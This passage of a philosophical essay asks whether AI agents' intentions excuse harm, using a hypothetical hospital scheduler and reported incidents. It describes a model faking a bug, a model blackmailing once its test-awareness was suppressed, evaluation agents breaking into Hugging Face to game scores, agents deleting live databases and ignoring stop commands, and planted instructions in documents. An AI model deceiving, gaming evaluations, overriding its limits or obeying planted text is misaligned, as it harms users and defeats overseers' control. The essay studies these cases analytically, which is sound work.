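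3. From this average, work out a direction for each word, meaning the pattern of activations that makes the word more likely.
4. Score each word by how far the activations point in its direction, and list the words with the highest scores.

Apart from some rescaling, the score in the last step is just a sum of products:

score of a word = (word's direction) · (activations)

Swapping soccer for rugby was a test of this method. The researchers also checked whether the lens had found the part of a concept's representation that affects the model's answers. They divided representations into the part the lens picks out and everything else. The lens's part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. *J-Space*, an explanation by an outside writer, reproduces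 a small example on an open model.

The lens can show quite precisely when a model changes its plan. In one test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in a piece of software and couldn't, so it decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" ranked highly in the lens at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" ranked highly when it wrote "add", before anything in its own text suggested deception. If the judge found similar signs at the moment of the cancellation, she would have evidence that the scheduler already had a deceptive plan when it acted, rather than inventing a cover story later.

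She would still have to work out why the words were there. "Fake" and "fraud" also ranked highly when Claude Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results, because it had recognised that somebody was trying to trick it. An intention to avoid a wrong is particularly hard to identify, since an agent has to represent the wrong to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept more active than not mentioning it. "Harm" in the scheduler's activations could therefore mean that the scheduler was aiming at harm, trying to avoid it, or just reading a doctor's warning.

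Removing a representation and watching what the model does is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a test where Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never tried to blackmail him in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in its activations, these remarks fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So its good behaviour had depended partly on suspecting a test. In most of the other 167 runs, though, the reason for refusing in its trace was that blackmail was wrong. These refusals are some evidence of an intention to avoid wrongdoing, and better evidence than the original 180.

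A training experiment by the same researchers comes closer to finding a state that functions as such an intention. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on what it should be doing, and trained it to give thoughtful answers based on Anthropic's constitution. They trained it only on these reflections, but it also behaved better in uninterrupted tasks. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" had become active inside the model during the tasks, and when the researchers suppressed them, most of the improvement disappeared. Something in the model was therefore guiding it towards morally better conduct. But it could be a general leaning towards honesty, since nobody showed that it included a plan to avoid a particular wrong.

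Finding nothing in the activations proves little, because the lens covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it might miss a well-practised form of misconduct. This is a problem for the hospital, because a scheduler that cancels appointments all day is very well practised at cancelling them.

### Signs that a model knew

Developers have started to look for these signs before they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, has a section on the "internal representations mediating destructive actions". According to Failure First, Anthropic regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign that it knew the action was forbidden. An Anthropic researcher quoted by TechRadar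 also said that internal signals of concealment didn't always surface in the model's responses. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal evidence that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

Some of the misconduct resembles the hospital case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that when a user asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation job, it shut down others as well. If a scheduler cancelled more appointments than the hospital wanted while a feature for rule-breaking was active, it would be harder to argue that the scheduler had simply misunderstood the request.

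But an active feature doesn't establish that the model knew it was breaking a rule. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" may be active only because the code on the page is risky. To test whether the model represented the act as forbidden *to it*, researchers could run the same task again with explicit permission. If the feature for rule-breaking became inactive, it was tracking the lack of permission. If it stayed just as active, it was probably tracking the kind of act. Even a model that knew the act was forbidden might not have intended anything about the rule, just as someone can notice a "no entry" sign and walk past it without ever having planned to obey it.

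### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the July 2026 break-in that Hilbert discusses, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking part in a security evaluation. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning traces. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the traces, so they paraphrased some other passages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part.

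The agents don't seem to have wanted to harm Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The systems classified 97 as interested in how the scoring worked, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The break-in was therefore a means to their ends, and most of them intended it in the ordinary sense, even if they didn't intend any damage that followed.

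The agents also often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was off limits. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found many passages in which agents acknowledged that what they or others were doing was outside the task. It found none in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave its reasons for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

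For that agent, the trace is strong evidence against an intention to avoid this wrong, because the agent considered the relevant fact and decided to go on. The trace is consistent with the agent having started with an intention to stay within bounds and then dropped it, as Austin did with his ice cream, or never having had one. On Sliwa's account the difference doesn't matter, because either way the agent had no such intention when it acted.

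A few agents did hold back. One decided the activity was malicious and took no part. Another kept using its illegitimate access but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", in METR's paraphrase. A third asked the other agents to consent to its emailing a researcher for access to some data. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the third agent dropped it.

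These cases are the best evidence of avoidance intentions in the record, because the agents turned down something that would have served their purpose. The intentions could be very narrow. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email probably joined the attack itself, so it may have intended not to deceive a researcher while having no objection to breaking into a company. It is also unclear whether the agents held back because an act was wrong or because it was against the rules. The agent that vetoed the email, for example, first considered whether sending it would go against the task, then objected that it was probably unwanted contact or social engineering. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so. One dismissed the idea as not its task, and others saw no way to make a report.

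METR's report doesn't establish how common any of this was. The samples used to judge whether agents recognised the limits were small, and METR didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR warns that its summaries may be too charitable. The agents' traces could also have left out motives, as traces often do.

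Most of the other evidence a judge would want is missing. METR doesn't report any study of the agents' activations. It also couldn't rerun the research model behind about 95% of the agents with one fact changed, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The record shows that some agents knew they had gone beyond what was allowed and continued, and that a few set some limit on what they would do. For each of the several hundred others, a judge has to work out from that agent's own run what it intended when it joined in. An agent that wrote nothing about limits may have overlooked them, ignored them, or recognised them without writing that down.

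## When a system had the intention and still did harm

Suppose the scheduling agent cancelled an urgent appointment, but the judge finds good evidence that it intended to keep such appointments. On Sliwa's account, this intention excuses the agent only if something else explains the cancellation. For people, the explanation is usually a false belief, a slip or a loss of self-control, and machines have rough counterparts of these. Machines also have a counterpart of the diner who has no excuse because he calmly decides to take a second portion of ice cream.

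### The wrong label

In version 1, the patient's record was wrongly labeled "routine". An engineer can test how much the label mattered by correcting it and rerunning the model repeatedly from just before the cancellation. If the agent keeps the appointment almost every time, the false label explains the cancellation. If it still cancels in half the runs, the label mattered less, and the judge has less reason to believe that the agent had the good intention.

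She also has to work out whether the agent could have learned the truth. It has a good excuse if the hospital's labels are nearly always right and nothing else it had seen conflicted with this one. The excuse is much weaker if the agent had already come across a mention of a suspected tumour and didn't open the letter about it. A clerk with four hundred records can't read every letter in a morning, but an agent often can, so it seems fair to expect more checking from the agent. If the hospital hadn't given it access to the letters, it could still have asked somebody.

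In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Notebookcheck, the agent was working in a test environment when it came across login details that didn't match. Instead of stopping to ask, it deleted the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and attributes the deletion to a misinterpretation of the task. Anyone about to delete something permanently has an obvious reason to find out what it is first, so this agent's ignorance looks more like that of careless Jones, who didn't read the label, than like an innocent error.

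### False statements and made-up quotations

The same distinction applies when a model confidently states something false. If it couldn't look anything up and repeated an error common in its training text, it is like someone misled by a good encyclopaedia. But a model with a search tool has neglected a check if it doesn't search when the answer matters and there is reason for doubt. The model can sound equally sure in both cases, so the judge has to look at which tools it had and what it did with them.

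Made-up quotations are harder to excuse. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. 404 Media found that one of them wasn't on the blog, and Shambaugh, quoted by Techdirt, said that he had never written them and that they seemed to be AI inventions. If the AI tool could open the blog, it neglected an easy check, and if it couldn't, it could still have paraphrased or made clear that it hadn't seen the text. Readers take quotation marks to mean that somebody has seen the words, so a plan to quote accurately has to include looking at them. The tool would have had an excuse if, for example, it had found the false quotations on a web page that it had good reason to trust.

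### A lost mark and a lost rule

In version 3, the agent marked the urgent appointment to be kept, but a software fault dropped the mark. If the agent sent the right command and the calendar software garbled it, the case is like the mug slipping out of a soapy hand. The agent's intention guided everything it did, as the log of its commands would show.

The case is less simple if the agent was relying on the mark to remember the appointment. By the time it cleared the list, it may no longer have had any intention about this patient. But it could still have intended to cancel only unmarked appointments, after carefully marking the urgent ones. That plan is good enough, and the agent then has the same excuse as innocent Jones, because it didn't know that a mark was missing.

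Agents often lose instructions during long tasks. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a task exceeds that limit, the software around the model has it or another model summarise the work so far, a step engineers call *compaction*, and the agent continues from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent's intention to avoid something is therefore especially easy to lose when it depends on such an instruction.

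In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, let the session run on, and then made requests that the rules forbade. While the rules were in view, no model broke them. After the session was compacted into a summary once, the models broke them 30% of the time. Five of the models, examined more closely, committed no violations when the summary kept the rule and broke it 38% of the time when it didn't. In a further test on one model, a summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and putting the rule back stopped them. Since only the text in front of the agents had changed, they hadn't broken the rules by yielding to temptation.

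Forgetting a rule excuses an agent only if its plan is still adequate given what it can see. An agent couldn't guess a forgotten rule about which channel to use for status reports, but it shouldn't need a rule to know not to wipe a hospital's records. Chen's results fit this distinction. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies like the reporting rule, but by only 6 for seriously harmful acts, such as destroying a live database, which models often refuse anyway.

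An agent may also be at fault for not guarding against forgetting. In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa imagines someone who snaps at a colleague because she hasn't had her coffee. If she knows this happens to her, she may be at fault for not keeping an emergency jar of instant coffee in the house. Similarly, an agent working from a summary could reread the hospital's rules before cancelling appointments in bulk, provided it can tell that earlier text is missing and the rules are stored somewhere.

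It also matters which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1, one model Chen tested, broke the rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% of the time when working from a DeepSeek model's. In the second case, it was like a clerk who gets a bad handover from the previous shift.

The judge should also check when the rule disappeared. Salle and colleagues told agents to rebuild a program without copying the original, and some cheated. Those agents started cheating before their context was first compacted into a summary, so losing the rules can't have been the cause. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the rule to be lost, because an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to restate the rule in its summary.

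A model can stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, a model's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 20% at the twenty-fifth. Its compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%, perhaps because the results kept appearing in its answers and served as reminders, which obeying a prohibition usually doesn't provide. This lapse is closer to riding past the bookstore out of habit, despite meaning to stop, than to forgetting the plan. It is a weaker excuse than forgetting because the model could still read the rule.

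In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported a case in which the earlier and later harms probably need separate verdicts. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete from her inbox, but not to act until she said so. It started deleting them anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. That partly excuses the first deletions. But she then wrote "Do not do that" and, a minute later, "Stop don't do anything", and the agent carried on. The lost instruction can't excuse those later deletions, unless the software was holding her messages back until the job was finished. A log of what the model had received before it issued each command would show whether that happened.

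### "Panicked instead of thinking"

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. During a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

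If the agent still intended to respect the freeze but had lost the ability to act on that intention, it might have an excuse. The only evidence for this in the published accounts is what the agent said afterward. Tom's Hardware reports that it said it "panicked instead of thinking" when Lemkin probed for reasons. When asked for a score, it also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. It may have said it panicked because it was asked for a reason, just as it presumably gave a number because it was asked for one. Models learn from text in which people often blame panic for their disasters.

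In a post quoted by California Insider, Lemkin also says he "pushed Replit to explain why" after catching it in a false claim about tests. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, argues that a model's replies match the persona the conversation suggests, so pressing it to admit its mistakes mostly makes it answer like an incompetent assistant. This is a software blogger's opinion, not an experimental finding, but it is another reason not to take the confession at face value.

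A model might still be in something like a panic when it acts, as Claude Opus 4.6 perhaps was when it decided to fake a bug. But Opus then had a deceptive plan to carry out, which is quite different from losing control. Even if someone had found signs of panic in the Replit agent's activations, the agent could have been changing its plan rather than losing control.

A more informative test would be Holton and Shute's, which is whether everything that self-control normally governs has failed. A model that had lost control might repeat one command endlessly, write nonsense or abandon its task. Yue's agent did none of this. It proposed to "trash EVERYTHING" older than a certain date that wasn't on its keep list, so it was still taking care to spare some emails. Lemkin accused the Replit agent of hiding what it had done. If he was right, the agent was still controlling what he found out, much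 like the attacker who puts on gloves.

This test can mislead when applied to machines, though. A tired person's restraints tend to fail together because they all depend on her self-control. But compaction can delete one prohibition from an agent's text and leave the goal intact, so the agent behaves as if it had dropped an inconvenient rule. The judge should therefore first check whether the rule was still in the text. If the freeze was no longer in the Replit agent's text, the agent had forgotten it. If the freeze was still there and the agent competently wrote commands that broke it, the agent had probably given up any intention to respect the freeze, or never had one.

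The agent may also have been confused about which database it was using. Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. Such a mistake would help explain why the agent touched live data, but not why it went ahead without the human approval its instructions required. Lost control is only one of several possible explanations, and the word "panicked" is weak evidence for it.

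The agent also incorrectly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway and got his data back. Lemkin called the agent a liar, but Fortune reports that he also considered that it might not have known about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description that says the rollback function covers "any database changes" in the development environment. That may not have settled whether it would work on live data, but it was a good reason to try it, or at least not to call recovery impossible. Without evidence that the agent knew better, negligence seems a more likely explanation than a lie.

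### Planted instructions and insistent users

Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, and a third party can plant instructions in it. Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction to cancel other patients' appointments, and the scheduler follows it.

If the line persuades the agent of something false, such as that the clinic has closed, the agent has been deceived. As with the wrong label, it has an excuse unless it had reason for doubt and a way to check. If the line gives an order and the agent obeys, the case looks more like hypnosis, because the agent carries out someone else's plan without assessing it. But this comparison makes a poor excuse. If any order in any document can redirect the agent, it is hard to argue that it ever had a stable intention to protect patients.

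The judge can test how far this obedience goes by using a copy of the system that has no access to real patients. If the agent follows minor planted orders but rejects obviously terrible ones, it is still assessing what it reads. It is then more like a gullible clerk who obeys an unsigned note in a file than like someone under hypnosis. The agent was negligent if it could easily have seen that the order came from a letter and not from the hospital.

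A forgery that would have fooled anyone can excuse the agent. But if the agent obeys every order it reads, the problem is in the agent, not its circumstances, so its plea would be for an exemption rather than an excuse. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, thinks pleas for AI systems are generally pleas for exemption.

Pressure from a user can also take several forms. Suppose a manager tells the scheduler to free an urgent patient's slot. The scheduler refuses at first, but cancels the appointment after he repeats the demand nine times. If he threatened it, people may call this duress. But on Sliwa's account, a threat excuses an agent only by disturbing its reasoning or self-control, so the judge would need evidence that the scheduler's other work had also deteriorated. If he told it that a consultant had approved the change, he may have deceived it.

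If he merely insisted, the judge can replay the conversation with his repeated demands replaced by neutral text of the same length. If the agent still cancels, it has probably lost track of its reason for refusing. If it cancels only when he insists, though he gives it no new reason, it has revised an intention it should have kept. This is weakness of will in Holton's sense and doesn't excuse the agent.

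Someone might object that training has made the agent so eager to please that it can't refuse the manager. The judge can test this by raising the stakes. If the agent gives in even when the patient would certainly die, it may be unable to refuse. If it refuses then but gives in when she would only get worse, it could have refused in that case too.

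## Whether lacking the intention excuses the harm

On Sliwa's account, an agent has no excuse if it dropped a good intention under pressure or never formed one. In version 2 of the hospital case, the agent read the label "urgent" and cancelled the appointment anyway, to shorten the list. According to *The Power of Excuses*, lacking the intention to avoid wrongdoing is the failing we blame an agent for, so that lack doesn't excuse the agent here.

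### Why the lack can't be the excuse

When someone does wrong, we normally infer that she had no morally adequate intention. An excuse blocks this inference by giving another cause for the wrong, such as a false label or a lost mark. Saying that an AI system had no such intention doesn't block the inference, because it only states the conclusion.

If lacking the intention to avoid wrongdoing excused harm, the people who gave the least thought to others would have the best excuses. The cheating student could defend herself by saying that she had never intended to be truthful, and the cynical doctor by saying that she had never planned for the patient's welfare.

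A long record of such conduct makes an excuse even less plausible. Sliwa imagines someone asking her to go easy on Mike for being mean because he had a deadline. She answers that Mike is always mean, with or without deadlines, so there is no reason to think that stress kept him from acting on a good intention this time. Similarly, if the scheduler also cancels urgent appointments on quiet days, a heavy workload doesn't explain why it cancelled this one.

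An agent can lack a good intention and still have an excuse for a particular wrong. Suppose the agent in version 1, which saw the false label "routine", would have cancelled even if the label had correctly said "urgent". It had no intention to protect urgent patients, but a careful agent that saw the same label would have cancelled too. The agent arguably has an excuse because the false label is enough to explain the cancellation, but its indifference is no part of that excuse.

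Anyone who still thinks that lacking the intention excuses the harm needs another reason. Perhaps the system couldn't have formed the intention or understood why it mattered. Perhaps its makers are to blame for its aims, or Sliwa is wrong about what an excuse is.

### A system that couldn't have intended better

Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea. Tollon illustrates the first with Liana, whose neighbour on a plane spills a drink on her. She has good reason to resent him if he smirks and pours it on her, but not if turbulence jolted his arm. The turbulence excuses this one spill, and he is still someone she could resent on another occasion. The second kind concerns the person, for instance that he is a small child. It leads us to take what Strawson called the "objective attitude", in which we manage or train someone without thinking that he deserves praise or blame. Tollon's example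 is that we punish small children to help them develop, not because they deserve it.

Strawson thought that a plea of exemption changes how we see the agent. Sliwa adds that it also changes how we see the act, because an exempt agent, like a sleepwalker who treads on your foot, does harm but no wrong. So if the scheduling agent is exempt, it has done no wrong that needs excusing.

Some philosophers use the word "excuse" more broadly. Pamela Hieronymi, for example, counts not being a member of the moral community as an excuse. In that sense, a system incapable of moral agency does have an excuse. But its incapacity excuses it, and the missing intention is only a consequence of that incapacity.

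The difference between an excuse and an exemption still matters to the patient, because even a human clerk with an excuse would owe her an apology, while an exempt system owes her nothing. If a person owes her something, it is for their own part in the harm.

Something that never forms intentions can't have self-control in Sliwa's sense, because it has no intentions to act on. So the simple optimiser in version 4 lacks a capacity that she thinks moral agency requires, and it is exempt whether or not it knows right from wrong.

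It is less clear whether the agent in version 2 is exempt. In Semler's example, Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house, and whether Tommy did wrong depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler also distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, which can act wrongly, from *responsible* moral agents, which can be responsible for what they do. Under this distinction, a system could act wrongly without being responsible.

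If the scheduler were a system of that sort, it would have wronged the patient, but nobody could properly hold it responsible. This comes closest to what people seem to mean when they say that a machine's lack of intention excuses it. Sliwa's account seems to rule out such a case, because she thinks that anyone who does wrong is responsible for it in some way. Even on Semler's view, though, the system would escape blame because it lacked the capacities for responsibility. A system that had those capacities but formed no good intention would still be open to blame.

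In a thesis completed in January 2025, Semler concludes that existing AI systems are neither type of moral agent, because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally, and because they lack moral understanding and don't respond to moral reasons. Researchers have since found signs of planning inside language models, so the claim about mental states and intention now looks less secure. The claim about moral understanding is harder to test, because a system can give the right answer to a moral question without understanding why it is right.

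Semler thinks a system could be a moral agent without being conscious, although it would then be unsuited to some roles in the moral community. Carissa Véliz disagrees. She calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that something that can't feel anything can't understand what is bad about hurting someone, and therefore can't be a moral agent. If she is right and no present system is conscious, then all present systems are exempt, and better training in ethics wouldn't change that. But a person who has never been able to feel physical pain can still understand why it is wrong to break someone's arm, so understanding a harm doesn't always require having felt it. This doesn't refute Véliz, who could answer that the person knows other kinds of suffering, such as grief.

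Tollon reaches a similar conclusion about present systems by another route, using three senses of responsibility from the philosopher David Shoemaker:

- **Attributability** concerns character. We admire or disdain someone for what an act shows about what she cares about.
- **Answerability** concerns judgement. We expect someone to be able to justify what she decided.
- **Accountability** concerns regard for others. We are angry with someone who gave too little weight to our interests.

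Tollon thinks that AI systems are exempt in all three senses because they don't care about anything, can offer technical explanations but no justifications, and can't weigh anyone's interests. This reasonably described the recommendation systems and self-driving cars Tollon discussed in 2022. But a current language-model agent can compare two patients' needs and defend its choice in moral terms. That might be real weighing or a good imitation of it, so a judge has to examine the particular system before exempting it.

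She also has to establish that the system can form intentions before she can learn anything from Sliwa's inference. The version 2 agent's cancellation lowered the probability that it had a good intention from about 0.55 to 0.11. For the simple optimiser, that probability was zero before and after the cancellation, and it would have been zero if the appointment had stayed in the calendar. Lacking a good intention isn't a failing in the optimiser either, just as a stone can't see but isn't blind. So both systems had no intention to avoid wrongdoing, but saying so criticises only the version 2 agent, and only if that agent could have had one.

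### Knowing the words

The agent in version 2 might be able to plan and to discuss medical ethics intelligently, but be unmoved by any of it. Philosophers have argued for decades about psychopaths, who seem to be like this.

Neil Levy argues that psychopaths aren't blameworthy, because they can't grasp moral reasons. He cites research suggesting that they have trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions. If a man sees no deeper objection to hitting someone than to wearing pyjamas to the office, he may know that people forbid hitting without understanding what is wrong with it.

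Matthew Talbert thinks a psychopath can be blameworthy even if he can't see why his actions are wrong. The psychopath knows his victim will suffer and doesn't count this as a reason to stop. His victim resents him for that disregard, which is just as real if he can't see why it is wrong. Talbert considers blame a kind of protest, which can be appropriate even if it will never get through to the wrongdoer.

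Shoemaker's distinctions allow a position between these two. As Tollon explains it, resentment may be out of place because psychopaths can't take the point of view of the people they hurt, but we may still despise their character and expect them to give reasons for what they did. This seems to fit the mixed feelings people often have about psychopaths.

Neither Levy nor Talbert thinks that lacking a good intention excuses anyone. Levy thinks the psychopath isn't blameworthy because he can't understand moral reasons, but that someone who understands them and ignores them is. Talbert thinks the psychopath is blameworthy too.

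Levy's argument would apply to the scheduler only if someone showed that the scheduler's fluency about morality doesn't amount to understanding. Semler's imagined chatbot would be a good candidate for fluency without understanding, since it sorts moral rules from conventions when asked but misses the same features in conversation. The chatbot might also be exempt on Sliwa's account, because fluency isn't enough to establish moral knowledge. But failing to act on moral reasons doesn't prove ignorance, since plenty of people cheat on their taxes knowing that they shouldn't.

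Talbert's argument applies only if the scheduler disregarded the patient. The optimiser represents nothing about her interests, so it can't disregard them, and Talbert's criticism doesn't apply to it. The agent in version 2 had registered that the case was urgent, and its trace might show that it gave this no weight against the target. That would look like disregard, if anything a machine does can. But the agent might have processed "urgent" as just another word in a field, without representing what delay would do to the patient. It would then have overlooked her interests without taking any attitude towards them.

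The judge can test this by giving the agent the same case in two ways. In the first, she describes the patient and asks whether a clerk should cancel the appointment. In the second, she puts the patient's record among hundreds of others and tells the agent to shorten the list. If the agent answers the question correctly but still cancels the appointment during the task, she can rerun the task with one added sentence, such as "Consider what each cancellation would do to the patient."

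If the agent then keeps the appointment and gives the patient's condition as its reason, it probably has the understanding but didn't use it. We would usually call a person who behaved like this thoughtless, and thoughtlessness doesn't exempt someone from blame. If the reminder doesn't change what the agent does but orders from the hospital do, the agent may be unable to treat a patient's condition as a reason while working on a list. That would be some evidence for exempting it from blame in this kind of work, even if it talks well about ethics elsewhere.

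A psychopath's disregard usually extends to most of his life, whereas a language model's may depend on the format of its task. In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, for example, safety training removed misbehaviour from conversations but left much of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. A single verdict on whether "the model" understands morality could therefore be misleading. Sliwa allows that people can be temporarily exempt, as sleepwalkers are, so she could presumably allow a system to be exempt in one kind of task but not another.

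### Aims that somebody else installed

Another defence accepts that the agent could form intentions and understand moral reasons, but holds that its aims weren't its own. Hakli and Mäkelä argue this way in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They note that philosophers often argue against robot responsibility by naming a capacity robots lack, such as consciousness or higher-order thought, and that engineers then reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that robots could have all these capacities, but argue that robots still might not be responsible, because of how they got those capacities.

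They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has chosen a more varied life. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he secretly has her brainwashed to share Ann's values. Ann and Beth are now alike in the relevant respects, and Beth would approve of her new life if she thought it over. But Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, because Beth's new values came from manipulation.

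Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, and it isn't autonomous if its values come from compulsion.
2. A value is compelled if the agent's psychology prevents it from getting rid of the value, and the agent didn't arrange this itself.
3. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn.
4. Engineers give it that objective, and it can't get rid of it.
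5. So the objective is compelled, and this undermines the robot's responsibility for what it does as a result.

Beth had values of her own before the dean interfered, whereas a newly built robot has none. But Mele also describes a devil who creates a person with values she can't get rid of, and he counts those values as compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä defend the same history-based argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

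The obvious reply is that genes, parents and schools shape people before they can object, and we still hold adults responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that not all outside influence is manipulation. They describe a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a few years of bloodshed he begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly all his beliefs and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing shaped his values but didn't prevent him from changing them.

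This is a good answer for values like the mercenary's, but people also have some motives they can't get rid of. Nobody chose to mind pain, for example, and hardly anyone could stop minding it, yet we still blame someone who lets a friend take a beating to avoid one himself. So having an unchosen, permanent motive isn't enough to remove responsibility. It matters more whether the person could have kept that motive from leading to the wrong, perhaps by forming a better plan.

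Steps 3 and 4 are also doubtful for learned agents. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function in reinforcement learning as something the robot wants. But a trained system may aim at something else, as the CoinRun agent did when it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, an aim its designers hadn't given it. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that compulsion needs no manipulator, so an aim that arises by accident in training can be compelled too. That is consistent with Mele's view, but it makes training look less like the dean's brainwashing and more like the ordinary luck of temperament.

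Their argument is stronger if it is about what a system can do to change its aims after training. The mercenary had years to change, and his doubts carried over from one day to the next. A scheduling agent can reconsider a plan during a run, but it normally can't change its weights, and it starts the next run without the conclusions it reached in the last. If training gave it a strong preference for short lists, it may have very little opportunity to outgrow that preference. This seems like a reason to blame the agent less than a person who has had a lifetime to reflect, but it doesn't exempt the agent from blame if it could have acted differently at the time.

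Semler's thesis opens with an English-speaking extraterrestrial called TJ who arrives on Earth. Semler asks whether our view of TJ would change if we learned that TJ had been born, designed in a laboratory or conjured up by a magician. TJ's origin seems to matter mainly as evidence of what TJ can do now. If TJ could revise any value in the light of good reasons, it is hard to see why having been designed in a laboratory should matter, and being born would make little difference if TJ could never revise any of them.

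Manipulation is a more convincing defence when someone interferes with an agent that already had decent aims. Suppose the scheduler arrived at the hospital with a reliable policy of protecting urgent patients, and a manager secretly had it retrained to optimise only the length of the list. This case is much closer to Beth's. The patient would have good reason to direct her anger at the manager. But it is unclear whether the retrained scheduler is the same agent with new values or a different agent, and only the same agent could claim that someone had taken its values away.

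In any case, an argument from origin applies equally to agents with and without good intentions. If training makes an agent's aims not its own, this is true of both the agent in version 2 and the careful agent in version 3, which marked the appointment to be kept. Neither would be responsible, and the careful agent would deserve no credit for its care. So even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, the agent in version 2 is excused because of its history, and its lack of a good intention makes no difference.

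A terrible upbringing might excuse someone in a different way, by making it unfair to expect better of them. Kelly argues this about a mistreated child who bullies another. This is the most promising way to excuse an agent that lacked a good intention, because it can excuse the child even though the child acted wrongly and from bad motives. It would excuse the scheduler only if it were unfair to expect better of a system that training had rewarded for, say, ignoring labels.

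But the child moves us partly because he is himself a victim, and full blame would add to his suffering. If nothing can be good or bad for the scheduler, nothing can be unfair to it. Kelly's argument would then support only the weaker claim that we shouldn't expect a system to do what its training gave it no chance to learn. If the scheduler does have interests, the comparison is closer, and its training might lessen the blame.

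### What the rival accounts imply

The defence may fail only because Sliwa's theory of excuses is wrong, so the table applies the main rival accounts to versions 2 and 4. It assumes that the agent in version 2 has the capacities for moral agency, because an agent without them would be exempt.

| Account of excuses | Version 2: the agent read "urgent" and cancelled to shorten the list | Version 4: the simple optimiser found the shortest list |
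|---|---|---|
| Obligation | No excuse, because it made a choice that it had an obligation not to make | No wrong, because it made no choice |
| Character | An excuse if the cancellation shows no bad motive or trait, but none if it shows callousness | No character or motive to criticise, so an excuse if it did wrong at all |
| Care | No excuse, because it cared too little about the patient | No care, so no excuse of this kind, but presumably an exemption |
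| Good intention | No excuse, because the wrong reflects the lack of an adequate intention | An exemption, so harm without wrong |

The Obligation Account leads to the same conclusion about version 2 as Sliwa's account, but for a different reason. On Wallace's view, the agent would have an excuse if the choice it actually made was permissible, as it might have been if the slot had gone to a patient in greater danger. But choosing a shorter list over an urgent patient isn't permissible. The agent's intention matters here because it helps show which choice it made.

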